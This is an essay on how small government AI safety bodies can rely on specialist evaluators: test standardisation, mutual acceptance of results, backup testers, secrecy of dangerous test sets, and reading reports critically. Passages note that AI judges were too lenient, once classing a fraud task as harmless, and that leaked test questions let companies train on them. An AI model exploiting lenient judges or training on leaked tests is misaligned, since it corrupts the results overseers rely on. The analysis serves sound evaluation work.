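*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, covers tests that a computer grades. It leaves out tests of agents, attempts to break a model's safeguards, assessments that need experts, and trials that measure how much a model helps a human user. It also leaves out how to build a test and how to interpret the results. The network has therefore agreed on the tests that a small body could most easily run itself, but not yet on the expensive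 ones that it would most want a specialist to run. Members plan to work on tests of agents next.

Even a simple test is hard to standardise, because a model's score depends on the prompts and settings the tester uses. Under the guidance, testers should always grade answers in the same way but may need different prompts and settings for each model to do its best. Suppose a specialist spends three weeks finding good prompts for one model and one day on another. If the first scores 60% and the second 40%, nobody can tell how much of the gap is due to the models. A medicines laboratory verifies a fixed procedure, whereas an AI tester may have to keep improving its procedure to find out what a model can do.

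Two features of the joint exercises could become something like a method transfer. In the cybersecurity tests, the members ran the same baseline to check that their systems were set up consistently before they changed anything. In the fraud and data leak tests, Australia, Japan and South Korea checked Singapore's human judgements of the English answers. Before offering a new test to the network, a specialist could ask another body to run the same baseline and check the specialist's human judgements. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models also requires evaluations to be reproducible, which may push companies and testers towards common procedures.

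### Accepting another body's result

EU states must accept one another's batch certificates, but members of the AI network have no equivalent duty. The network's founding statement mentions sharing information and developing tests together, and CSIS described its decisions as made by consensus or by members opting in. The AI Office's new powers do not oblige it to accept British or American evaluations, or oblige Britain or the United States to accept the Office's.

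A binding rule would also be difficult to write, because AI tests seldom have an agreed pass mark. A tablet must contain a specified amount of its active ingredient, but there is no international limit on how many hacking puzzles a model may solve. Even a pass in the fraud and data leak tests depended on judgement. Testers had to decide, for example, whether it was harmful for an agent to send a patient's personal data to a doctor without removing the name.

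States could more easily agree to accept measurements and leave decisions to each government. CSIS compares common definitions to a measuring stick on which countries can choose different levels of risk. A specialist might report that a model completed a simulated attack in six of 20 attempts, under stated conditions. One government could then ask the company for more safeguards while another allowed the release. Medicines agencies decide on recalls in a similar way.

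Secrecy makes it harder for one body to accept even another's measurements. Questions that test whether a model can help make a biological weapon may themselves help someone make one. If the questions leak, companies could also train models on them, which would make later scores meaningless. UK AISI's summary of a Canadian paper on reporting describes "selective disclosure", in which testers explain a test's purpose and method but withhold dangerous datasets and the details of successful jailbreaks. According to CSIS, the law may prevent institutes from sharing sensitive information about models at all.

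States that already share intelligence are therefore the most likely to accept one another's biology results. Other states might receive only a conclusion. They would have much less reason to rely on that than on a medicines certificate, because control laboratories share their detailed results.

### A second tester

The AI network has no equivalent of the medicines network's back-up laboratories, but its members have already repeated some of one another's work. Japan and Australia ran their own tests in Japanese and Mandarin Chinese alongside Singapore's. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) confirms that three members ran the cybersecurity tests, so two would still have been running them if the UK had dropped out.

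A second AI tester is cheaper than a second vaccine laboratory in one respect, because it can copy software in minutes and needs no animals or reagents. It still needs people who can repair the simulated network when it breaks, and its own access to the model. Losing that access is the most likely way for two testers to fail together. If the UK and Japan were the two specialists in testing for cyber attack, a single American restriction on sharing models abroad could stop both. Such a restriction is a real possibility, because earlier in 2026 the US government blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national.

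The network could reduce this risk by pairing bodies that get access to models in different ways. CAISI tests models from its own country, the United States, while the UK has agreements with companies and the EU AI Office has legal powers. The UK institute and the AI Office would be less likely to lose access at the same time than two bodies that both depend on the US government's goodwill. They would need to agree in advance on what they could share, because the AI Office must protect the confidential information it obtains from companies.

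A second tester is also useful when nothing has gone wrong, because it can show how much a result depends on who ran the test. The UK, Australia and the EU all used a version of the hacking puzzles that the US centre had adapted. If that version contained a fault, all three could have repeated it. A second body should therefore run the specialist's test and, at least occasionally, a different test for the same risk.

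### What a small body must keep

A small body that relies on a specialist still has to decide what its government needs to know and what to do with the answer. According to UK AISI's summary, the French institute advises testers with limited resources to begin by asking who will make a decision and which results would change it. A small body could use this advice to choose which tests to request. For example, it would have little reason to request a month of cyber tests if no result would lead its government to act.

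It also needs people who can find the weak points in a report, and the cybersecurity tests give examples of what to look for. Agents ran into faults in the test computers on 13 to 40% of the tasks they failed, so some of the failures may reflect these faults more than the models' abilities. One model used up its allowance of tokens, the pieces of text it reads and writes, in about 81% of its failures on the harder puzzles. When the testers doubled the allowance, it solved almost no more puzzles, so the limit probably caused few of those failures.

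The number of attempts matters as well. The testers gave each agent ten attempts at a task. A model that can solve a task one time in five will fail all ten about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). A report of no successes therefore doesn't prove that the model can't do the task, and someone at the relying body should know to ask how many attempts the model had.

Even published reports of the same exercise can conflict. The statistical analysis by Seah and colleagues found that a higher "temperature", a setting that makes answers more random, reduced the success of Model E but not of Model F. In UK AISI's summary, Model F was affected and Model E was not. One of them may contain an error, or the summary may draw on a different analysis. The discrepancy is minor, but a body that planned its own tests from the summary alone could choose the wrong settings, and would notice only if someone read the full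 report.

Reading how the agents behaved is at least as important as checking the numbers. The two AI judges in the fraud and data leak tests disagreed with people in about 23% and 28% of cases, and were usually too lenient. In one case, the judges classified a task as harmless although it asked the agent to move money from stolen accounts. A small body needs the records as well as the score, so that its native speakers can read a sample in their own language and ask the specialist to explain the doubtful ones. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share* argues that testers should provide enough information for others to understand and trust their results.

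A small body could probably keep these skills most cheaply by continuing to run some tests. It can try automated tests on open models and adapt them to its own language, following the method in the AI network's guidance. Two or three engineers and a few part-time native speakers might be enough, although that is a guess. They would know how easily a bad prompt or a broken tool can ruin a result, though they would not be able to build a simulated network for cyber attacks.

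Biology and chemistry are harder, because the small body may not be allowed to see the questions. It could ask to place a security-cleared member of its staff in the specialist's team for several months. *Safer together* recommends staff exchanges to pass on knowledge. The staff member could not bring the questions home, but could tell the government whether the specialist had tested the model thoroughly.
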